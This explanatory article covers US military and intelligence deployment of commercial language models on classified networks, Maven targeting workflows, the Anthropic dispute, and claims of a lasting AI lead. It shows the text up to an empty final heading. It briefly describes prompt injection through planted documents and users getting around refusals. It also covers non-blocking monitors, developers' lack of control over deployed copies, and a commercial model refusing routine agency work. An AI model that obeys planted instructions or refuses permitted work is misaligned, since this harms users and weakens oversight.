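# Large language models in classified military and intelligence work, and the argument that leading in AI gives a state a lasting advantage

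## Classified networks, frontier models and the idea of a lasting lead

Large language models are computer programs that read and write text; chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Since 2024, armed forces and intelligence agencies, especially in the United States, have been moving commercial language models onto the closed networks that hold their classified information. Many officials, company executives and analysts expect the state with the best AI to gain an advantage that its rivals cannot undo. That expectation has become one of the main arguments against pausing or slowing AI development.

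The main customer is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The intelligence agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, collect and analyse secret information, and several of them belong to the Pentagon. Developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceX (which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI) train the models. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle rent out the data centres that run them, and software firms build them into products for analysts and soldiers. Anthropic's Claude, for example, was used on classified networks as part of Maven, a toolkit from the software firm Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some companies have more than one role, such as Google, which trains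 models and runs a cloud.

### Models, weights and agents

Given some text, a language model calculates how likely each possible "token" (which may be a word or part of one) is to come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to build an answer.

The calculation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers learned during training. The largest models have a trillion or more. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time, so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

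Running a finished model takes far less than training one. The operator needs a copy of the weights, electricity, software to pass requests in and answers out, and enough chips to hold the weights in fast memory. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, more than the memory of a typical AI chip, so operators spread a large model over a group of chips. Serving thousands of people at once takes many such groups.

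Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help, so developers of the strongest models guard their weights closely. Their ordinary customers never receive a copy and instead send text over the internet to a data centre, which sends text back. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A computer network with no route to the internet cannot exchange text with an outside data centre, so someone has to bring the weights and the chips inside.

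A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. When an analyst gives the model a secret document, the text becomes part of the input for that task, but this does not by itself change the weights. The model also lacks last night's intelligence unless a user or other software supplies it.

A chatbot answers and then waits for the next message. An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task over many steps using tools, such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. Software carries out each action the model proposes and feeds back the result, continuing until the task is finished or a limit is reached. An analyst might ask a chatbot to summarize a pasted report, or ask an agent to find every report on a certain port since March, compare them and draft an assessment. An agent with permission to send messages or change files can act on its own mistakes, while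 a chatbot's mistakes have no effect until a person acts on them.

### Secrets and separate networks

In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels of classification, based on the damage to national security that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is confidential if it could be expected to cause damage, secret if the damage would be serious, and top secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level when there is real doubt about which applies. Some material is also designated sensitive compartmented information, much of which concerns intelligence sources and methods, and is open only to people approved for that compartment.

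Two rules in the order were written with human clerks and analysts in mind but also matter for software that reads and summarises documents. Anyone who extracts or summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document, so a model's summary of a secret report is presumably secret as well. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals a connection that no single item reveals. People want language models partly to find connections across thousands of documents.

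The Pentagon keeps information of different sensitivity on different networks, and Electronic Design (2023) lists three main ones. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic and has controlled gateways to the internet. SIPRNet carries information classified up to secret. JWICS carries top secret and compartmented information, mainly for intelligence work. A network is "air-gapped" when it has no physical connection to less secure ones.

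These networks are separated from the internet to keep online hackers from reaching them and to block a route for sending out stolen data. The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, has called SIPRNet "an obvious target for cyber attacks". Its users must have a secret clearance and a need to know the information. Separation does little against insiders. Chelsea Manning, the army analyst behind the large leak of 2010, had legitimate access to the networks she copied files from.

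Staff must bring every update, data set and new program onto an isolated classified network through controlled transfers, so people who work on these networks tend to get new software later than the public does. Developers replace language models every few months, so this delay can leave an intelligence analyst with an older model at work than at home.

### The Impact Levels

The Pentagon uses a separate scale for data it puts in a cloud, meaning shared data centres that a provider operates for many users. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, grades cloud services by Impact Level (IL). The grade depends on how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if someone leaked it, altered it or made it unavailable. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) has four levels, numbered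 2, 4, 5 and 6.

| Level | Information it covers | How military users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy protects | NIPRNet or another approved connection |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet or another approved connection |
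| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet or another approved circuit |

Moving from IL5 to IL6 means moving into classified work. DISA requires the whole infrastructure of an IL6 cloud to be dedicated and separate from the provider's other systems, and only a company under contract to a federal department may offer one. DISA still expects the IL6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial cloud, which helps explain why a commercial model can move to a secret network.

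GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, launched for unclassified use in December 2025. It started with Google's Gemini at IL5, and officials planned to extend it to IL6 and IL7, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*.

IL7 is harder to define because DISA's guide has no such level. DISA writes that missions above secret follow other policies and that the intelligence community has its own approved cloud services for them. An earlier edition had a section headed "Beyond Level 6", which DISA removed "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016). The Pentagon, under its newer name of War Department, still used the term IL7, without defining it, when it announced in May 2026 that eight companies would put their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks.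 Breaking Defense describes IL7 as "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, while Federal News Network writes of "highly restricted data".

Since IL6 already extends to secret, IL7 most likely refers to top secret material, perhaps including compartmented information. This is an inference from the numbering. DISA publishes its requirements for an IL6 cloud, but outsiders have no equivalent document for IL7, so they can't tell from an announcement that a model is approved for "IL7" which networks it may run on or under what safeguards.

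### Temporary, structural and decisive advantage

Officials and executives use "advantage" for things that differ greatly in size and duration. The smallest is a temporary edge on the battlefield. In Ukraine, new drones have often lost much of their value within months because the other side adapted its jamming. A language model that helped a headquarters sort reports faster than the enemy could would give a similar edge until the enemy had a comparable tool.

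A structural advantage persists and limits what rivals can do, even if it doesn't win any particular battle. Rivals may have to avoid certain conflicts, accept worse terms in negotiations or depend on technology that the leader controls. How long the advantage lasts depends partly on the lead, meaning the number of months a rival needs to match the leader's present capability, and partly on whether the leader can use that time to gain something that remains after the rival has caught up.

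The strongest form of a lasting lead is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his definition as technological and other superiority great enough to "achieve complete world domination". This requires far more than being stronger than everyone else. Mateusz points out that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the political outcome it wanted. Even a state that could win any war might not meet Bostrom's definition if winning meant considerable losses.

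Nuclear weapons show how one technology can confer different kinds of advantage. Sam Roggeveen argues in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that the bomb was decisive in the Second World War, but he doubts that coming second, third or fourth mattered as much in the Cold War. The American monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and it never gave the United States anything like world domination. Yet the few states with nuclear weapons still hold a structural advantage over the states without them, and it has constrained those states for decades.

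Advocates of staying ahead in AI rarely use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has written of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's. This is debatable, at least for Amodei's phrase, because a country can be militarily superior for a generation without being able to dominate the world.

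Government documents use such terms even more loosely. In a Biden administration memorandum on AI, the White House (2024) cited radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion as technologies that American institutions had pioneered "to gain a decisive edge". None of them made world domination possible, so "decisive" has its everyday military sense. President Trump replaced that policy in June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The memorandum defines terms such as "reliability" and "steerability", but not "advantage". The word "enduring" makes this a structural claim, but nothing in the text requires Bostrom's stronger claim.

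### How the two subjects meet

Some researchers and politicians support a pause, which would stop the development of more capable models for a time, or a slowdown, which would limit how fast they are developed. The American argument against both is that the state that leads in AI will gain an advantage its rivals cannot undo, and that China will take the lead if the United States stops or slows down while China carries on. The United States should therefore keep going, according to this argument.

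The same expectation drives the adoption of language models on classified networks. In the June 2026 memorandum, the White House told the military and the intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". It also gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing rules to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their staff. The stated purpose is "technological overmatch", a clear superiority over any opponent.

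Adoption in turn gives the government a stake in what developers do next, because an agency that always wants the newest model needs companies that keep producing newer ones. When the War Department announced the May 2026 agreements, it wrote that American leadership in AI "depends on a thriving domestic ecosystem of capable model developers". By then more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, and they had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there in five months. Users also get used to particular models quickly. After a dispute over permitted uses, the Pentagon set out to remove Anthropic's models from its systems, and Federal News Network reported that military users were slow to give them up.

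Models already installed would keep working during a pause, because a copy of the weights runs whether or not its developer trains a successor. The government would go without the next model and, in its own view, fall behind any rival that had not paused. However, in the same memorandum the White House demands systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", along with rigorous testing, and a buyer who takes those demands seriously has some reason to prefer fewer, better-understood releases.

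## How a commercial language model is put on a classified network

Anthropic and the Pentagon have spent much of 2026 in court, which has made Claude the best-documented commercial model on classified networks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, describes how Anthropic delivers its models and what it can do with them afterwards. Much of this rests on Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not rebut. A month later, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company in a parallel case, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Whether a developer can influence a model depends on the stage the model has reached.

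### Moving the weights

The developer trains the model on its own computers, outside any classified network, and may then prepare a separate version for the government. The Pentagon has used Anthropic's government version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The commercial version refuses some requests that are routine in government work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into such refusals in 2025 because it was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

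Staff then copy the model's files, and the software that runs them, into a data centre that a cloud company operates for classified work. They commonly check the copy by computing a short fingerprint of the files, called a hash, before the files leave and again after they arrive. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the files on the way. The check can't detect a flaw the model already had when it left the developer.

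The choice of cloud helped decide which model was deployed first. A defence official quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) said Claude was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud programme. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud and chips, xAI had partnered with Oracle, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft. Engineers adapt a model's software to particular chips and data centres, so moving to another company's cloud can undo months of work.

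Once the copy is running, the developer has no connection to it. According to the Northern District of California order, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. In a court filing covered in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company denied having any "kill switch". The cloud company and the Pentagon control the machines and can switch the model off or delete it, and the developer has to trust them to guard a copy of its most valuable property.

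In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into deployed models, and frozen weights do not drift. But even without an outside connection, a model can refuse a request or answer it badly because of something it learned in training. Michael had also said he could not accept a model that "stops working" in the middle of a mission. A deployed model could do that only because of behaviour it already had on delivery, so testers would have to find the fault before anyone relied on the model.

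### Approval and testing

Officials vet both the company and its product. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which clears contractors, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance. This clearance lets a company support classified projects. In June 2025, officials approved Claude for IL4 and IL5 systems, which hold only unclassified data. To run on a classified network, a system needs its own authority to operate. An official grants this after reviewing the system's security and formally accepting the remaining risk.

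The decision to approve a system covers its accounts, servers and network connections, so a system can pass even if its model gives wrong answers. The cloud company and the Pentagon therefore also evaluate each new Claude model before operational use. Their testers write prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the responses with a baseline and with the answers people would give. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

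Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that users will write, so they can miss rare faults. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and list everything it will do. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That helped Anthropic's case, but it also means that the models replacing Claude can't be fully checked either.

Testers are also under pressure to hurry. In the Department of War (2026) AI strategy, a memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to remove whatever slows authorisations, testing and certification. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he wanted offices to accept one another's authorisations quickly. He considered moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between a model's behaviour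 and what people intend. Sharing authorisations avoids a lot of duplicated paperwork, but an office that relies on another's review also takes on any problems the first reviewers missed.

### Retrieving secret documents

A newly installed model has not been trained on the classified documents stored on the network. The usual way to supply them is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages when a user enters a query and adds them to the prompt.

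The software first splits every document into passages. A smaller model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an analyst asks about shipments through a certain port, the software converts the question in the same way and compares it with the stored passages. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, treated as arrows, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software picks the highest-scoring passages that the analyst has permission to read and sends them to the language model with the question. The language model writes its answer from that text, ideally citing the original reports.

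The retrieval software must check permissions, because once a passage is in the prompt the model may repeat it to whoever is asking. If a document has the wrong permissions, the model will summarise it for someone who should not see it. The search can also miss the most important report, and the answer may still look complete. In an attack known as prompt injection, an opponent might plant instructions in a document that intelligence officers are likely to collect, hoping that the model will obey them.

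Retrieval does not change the model's weights. The retrieved passages may remain in logs or in the analyst's saved conversation, which the agency can protect and delete like other classified files.

### Training on secret documents

Training a model on the same documents would change its weights. The model might learn the agencies' jargon and patterns that span thousands of reports, which retrieval can miss because it supplies only a few passages at a time. However, the weights don't record which report a fact came from or who is allowed to know it. Language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, and a user can trigger this by accident or on purpose.

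If a developer trained a model on a report that named a secret informant, an analyst with a secret clearance but no access to that informant's compartment might ask a related question and receive the name. The retrieval software could have withheld the report from that analyst, but training stores the information in the model's weights, where it can't be withheld as a separate document. Further training could teach the model to refuse such questions, though users often find ways around refusals. Removing the information reliably could mean retraining from an earlier copy of the weights without the report.

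The cautious policy would treat the trained model as equal in sensitivity to the most sensitive document it learned from, and would open it only to people cleared for every document used to train it. An agency would then need separate models for separate compartments and lose some of the benefit of combining its information.

In March 2026 an unnamed defence official told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon was planning secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Earlier contracts also contain hints of closer technical cooperation. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers obtained through a lawsuit. According to these papers, the Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis and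 cybersecurity, and companies could receive military benchmark data sets and briefings on missions and threats.

"Refinement" might mean retraining a model or improving the prompts and tools around it. A developer can use the results of a benchmark, which is a set of test tasks, to learn where its model is weak without training on those tasks. The contract language therefore shows that the companies expected to adapt their models to military needs, but it is weak evidence that they have trained any model on classified information.

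### The analyst's software and the logs

Military users mostly reached Claude through other companies' products, especially Palantir's. When an analyst types a question, the product combines it with standing instructions and any retrieved passages, sends the full prompt to the model's servers on the same network, and displays the reply. The analyst may never see the full prompt. The software company has considerable influence over the answer without changing the model's weights, because its engineers write the standing instructions and decide what the model can search and what actions its output can trigger. A mistake in this work, such as cutting off the end of a long report, can spoil the answers even if the model works well.

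Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, explained in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in certain places. As of March 2026, she said, the military used it more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It could summarise intelligence, but it could not fire a weapon because it had no connection to "effectors", the systems that act on the physical world.

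On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything. Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. The logs stay on the classified network, where Pentagon administrators can read them and, depending on their permissions, so can cleared staff of the cloud and software companies. Only people with access to the logs can notice if a user breaks the rules. Anthropic's restrictions on military use are therefore contract terms that it has no technical means of enforcing. The Intercept recounts that Dario Amodei told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in a particular airstrike.

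An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a particular field. Cleared engineers working beside the users could spot failures that a developer outside the network would never hear of. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before release. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' contracts covering classified networks, which may include oversight terms.

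### From one supplier to eight

Microsoft made the first of these arrangements public in May 2024, when it switched on an isolated copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies. The agencies still had to test and accredit the service before using it regularly.

Later that year, Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform, hosted by Amazon, for data classified up to secret. Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, this was the first large language model operating inside classified systems. Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks, and says it has supported the military since June 2024. Microsoft's service had started some months before the Palantir arrangement, so these claims hold only if one counts only systems in approved, regular use, or only companies that deploy their own models.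 In November 2024, Fortune (2024) described much of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests.

The Pentagon began to spend more in July 2025, when it signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build tools for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", and these prototypes became the basis of the tools the Pentagon now uses on classified networks. All four companies also promised to brief the military on their models' performance and on where the technology was heading, and to comment on its AI strategy. Google agreed to tell the military about adversaries' AI techniques as well.

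The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. The Pentagon has good reason to ask developers, because they know things about their unreleased models that nobody else can. But they also want to sell those models, and their forecasts can't replace the government's own tests. Two of the documents suggest that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to minimise refusals. Both said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision.

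In February 2026 the Pentagon still had just two large generative models on its classified networks, and only Claude was a frontier model, according to Defense One. OpenAI, Google and xAI soon reached their own agreements for classified work. In May, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy their technology at IL6 and IL7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

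The War Department called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", although they supply different things. Nvidia is best known for chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are relevant here mainly for their cloud services. Michael said the Pentagon had deliberately combined infrastructure companies with developers of both proprietary and open models. The Pentagon can keep and run its own copy of an open-weight model even if it has a dispute with the developer.

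DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* notes that some of the eight companies may still have been waiting for authorisation to run their products on secret networks at the time of the announcement. Pentagon spokespersons did not respond when the outlet asked. The Miami Herald reported that, according to a Pentagon official, some companies had active contracts while others had only agreements, with formal contracts to follow. The Pentagon did not disclose how much it was paying each company.

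### GenAI.mil and the 30-day rule

Most Pentagon staff who use a language model at work do so on GenAI.mil, the separate platform for unclassified work. In his January strategy, however, Hegseth wanted the platform to give all three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels".

By May 2026, 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, more than 40 per cent of that workforce. In five months they had written "tens of millions" of prompts, an average of roughly 15 to 75 per person, or less than one per working day. Some people probably use it constantly, while many others have tried it a few times. The totals show wide access but don't measure how much the platform has changed anyone's work.

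In the same memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon could not work with models that are "months or years old". He ordered its chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. On a classified network, those 30 days have to cover the transfer, the security review, the evaluation and checks that existing software still works with the new model. These checks are necessary because the developer trains a new model instead of patching the old one, and the new model may respond differently to the same prompt.

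Adding suppliers took much longer than 30 days even on GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform. In February an official expected more frontier models to be widely available there before the summer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok did not join Gemini on the platform until 31 August.

Even a current model may be less useful at work than at home. One US official, quoted anonymously by Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, pays for Claude privately and claims to do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil offered no way for other programs to call the model, no access to an email inbox and no means of building agents. The last complaint seems to contradict the Pentagon's count of hundreds of thousands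 of agents on the platform, but the Pentagon may be counting simple assistants that users set up inside the chat window, whereas the official wanted agents that could work across email and other programs. The time saving is one person's estimate, but it suggests a problem that the 30-day rule does not address, because the rule sets a deadline for delivering the model and not for connecting it to other software.

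### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon had become so dependent on Claude that its leaders were startled when they considered losing it, as Ma (2026) recounts in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use, and on 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would stop using the company's products within six months. On 5 March its chief information officer gave all offices 180 days to remove them. Defence contractors also had to certify that they had stopped using Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk.

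A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was "simple", but changing everything people had built around Claude was slow. Engineers had to reconfigure the data they fed into the model, and the military had to rethink how it shared data in real time with intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. Staff then had to test whether the replacements behaved as expected. The Pentagon was not sure how much it used Claude, and was reportedly asking its commands to find out.

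Users also had to change their habits. Someone who has worked with one model for months learns which of its answers to check, but a new model makes different mistakes. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the new ones. The most skilled users had the most to relearn because their ways of working were the most customised.

Before the ban, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that replacing Claude could take from three months to more than a year. Michael expected a smooth change. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times,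 2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements across its classified systems.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. He said the Palantir work, including Maven, had switched months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The 180 days in the March memorandum would have run out on 1 September, so the migration was slightly late but well within the range of the early forecasts. It had unusually strong backing from a presidential order and a public deadline, so a routine change of supplier might well take longer.

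Vincent reported that Michael also said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. This is weak evidence about which model is best, because Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute. Users were also comparing newer models with the Claude version they already had, and they might have preferred any supplier's next release to that version.

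He said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. Hegseth's January strategy had already required AI systems to have parts that the military can replace quickly. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one of them withdraws, but it also means more new models to test. If three developers each released a model every three months, testers would receive an average of one a month, and those working to the 30-day rule would always have another waiting.

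## What military and intelligence agencies use the models for

Most of the known uses involve reading, searching or writing text. Armed forces produce a lot of it, from intercepted messages and patrol reports to target files and supply requests. Agencies rarely describe their classified uses, so outsiders rely on company demonstrations, purchasing records, anonymous officials and a few leaked or published memos.

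| Task | What goes in | What the model produces | What people do with it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Intercepts, field reports, foreign news | Translations, summaries, answers to questions | Analysts check the originals and write assessments | In use, with few details |
| Targeting | Reports, and detections from image-recognition software | Summaries of what is known about a target, suggested priorities | Officers approve or reject | In use in Iran, but the model's share is unclear |
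| Planning | Orders, positions of forces, supplies | Draft plans, simulated enemy reactions | Staff officers choose and revise | One report from Iran, otherwise mostly demonstrations and tenders |
| Cyber operations | Program code, facts about a network | Suspected flaws and ways to exploit them | Specialists confirm them, then repair or attack | Testing is well documented, attacks much less so |
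| Classification and office work | Documents, rules, notes | Proposed markings, drafts | Officials correct and sign | Office use is widespread, classification is a pilot |

### Sorting, translating and summarising intelligence

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can examine. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

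Language models help analysts work through the backlog of written material. An analyst might give one a batch of intercepted messages and ask for a translation, a summary of each and a list of those that mention a certain port. The analyst should check the output against the original messages before using it in an assessment, because a fluent summary can omit or invent a detail. Speech-recognition software must first turn spoken conversations into text.

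Published descriptions of this work are brief. According to Vision of Humanity, Claude put intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe a tool called Maven Threads, which lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded, and another tool for building assistants that draw on an organisation's own information. The Palantir documents do not show how often analysts use the tools or whether their assessments have improved.

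Outside researchers can at least test the same tasks on harmless documents. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot about military uses and tried it on some of them. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well, and kept the essential points when they changed the length and format. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, it gave a different list of suggestions for no apparent reason. They concluded that summarising and drafting were the most practical uses, and were more doubtful about jobs that need quick judgement in a changing situation. The version they tested was based on GPT-4 Turbo, which is far behind current models, so their doubts may be out of date.

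Israel has used commercial models for similar work. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen steeply after Hamas's October 2023 attack. Intelligence staff used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages and could then check the results against Israel's own targeting systems.

In March 2025 the Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was also building its own chatbot-like model from a huge collection of intercepted Arabic conversations. Commercial models learn from text that contains little everyday spoken Arabic, which gave the unit a reason to train its own. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the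 unit had put it into service.

The Pentagon has limited freedom to train models on classified data, partly because it lacks secure computers. James Mazol, its deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said it can't use commercial data centres for this training (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund government-owned data centres through a programme called "AI Arsenal".

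### One target's path through Maven

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented use of a language model in targeting. It began as Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The current system shows intelligence, maps, friendly forces and possible weapons on one screen.

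No published record describes how the system handled a real target from start to finish. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, gives an illustrative example in which an Iranian mentions on the messaging app Telegram that a missile launcher has passed the house. Pentagon demonstrations and CSIS's account of the software help fill in the steps, but exactly how the work is divided inside the classified system is partly guesswork.

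A message in Persian might mention a vehicle and give its location only as a neighbourhood. A language model can translate the message and pick out the vehicle, place and time, so that other software can put a tentative mark on a map. A single message is weak evidence, since its author may be mistaken or lying.

Maven then compares the message with other sources. In Hvylya's example, a satellite has detected signals from military radios in the same area. Locating a transmitter from its signals is a calculation that doesn't require a language model. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected its copy of Maven to 179 data sources by 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

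Image-recognition software, also called computer vision, now searches satellite or drone pictures of a neighbourhood for objects such as launchers. Engineers train it on pictures in which people have already marked such objects. When the software finds a suspected launcher, it draws a box around it and adds a label, which an analyst confirms, corrects or rejects. The software can scan thousands of pictures this way, but it can't explain why a launcher would be in a particular street.

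Once the analyst has confirmed the launcher, they can use the language model again, asking in ordinary English whether similar vehicles have stopped there before and which unit they might belong to. The software retrieves earlier detections and reports, and the model writes an answer from them. The answer might mention a clinic next door, but only if one of those records does. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can process thousands of detections, identify patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

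The user then marks the launcher as a target and asks for ways to strike it. A recommendation algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. Ordinary software can do this ranking, and a language model may only be needed to turn a typed request into a search or to explain the options. According to Vision of Humanity, a human officer reviews the recommendation and either authorises the strike or passes the file on for further approval. The user can send the order from the same screen and then assess the damage from drone or satellite pictures.

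Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections from one to the next by hand. Much of the time saved therefore comes from connecting databases and screens, which would help even without a language model.

An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that computer vision had made targeting roughly ten times faster and language models had made it roughly another five times faster. Together that would be a fiftyfold increase in speed, but the official apparently did not say how long targeting took before, and nobody has published measurements that outsiders could use to check the figure.

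A better-documented result comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Claude was added to Maven only in late 2024, so it is very unlikely to explain that result. Participants in an exercise also face less confusion than they would in a war.

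Israel's best-known targeting programs, Lavender and the Gospel, aren't chatbots. According to a 2024 investigation by +972, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and the Gospel recommended buildings to strike.

Maven grew from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war in Iran had begun. These numbers don't show how many users work on targets, since many may only look at the map or track supplies. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations.

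### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

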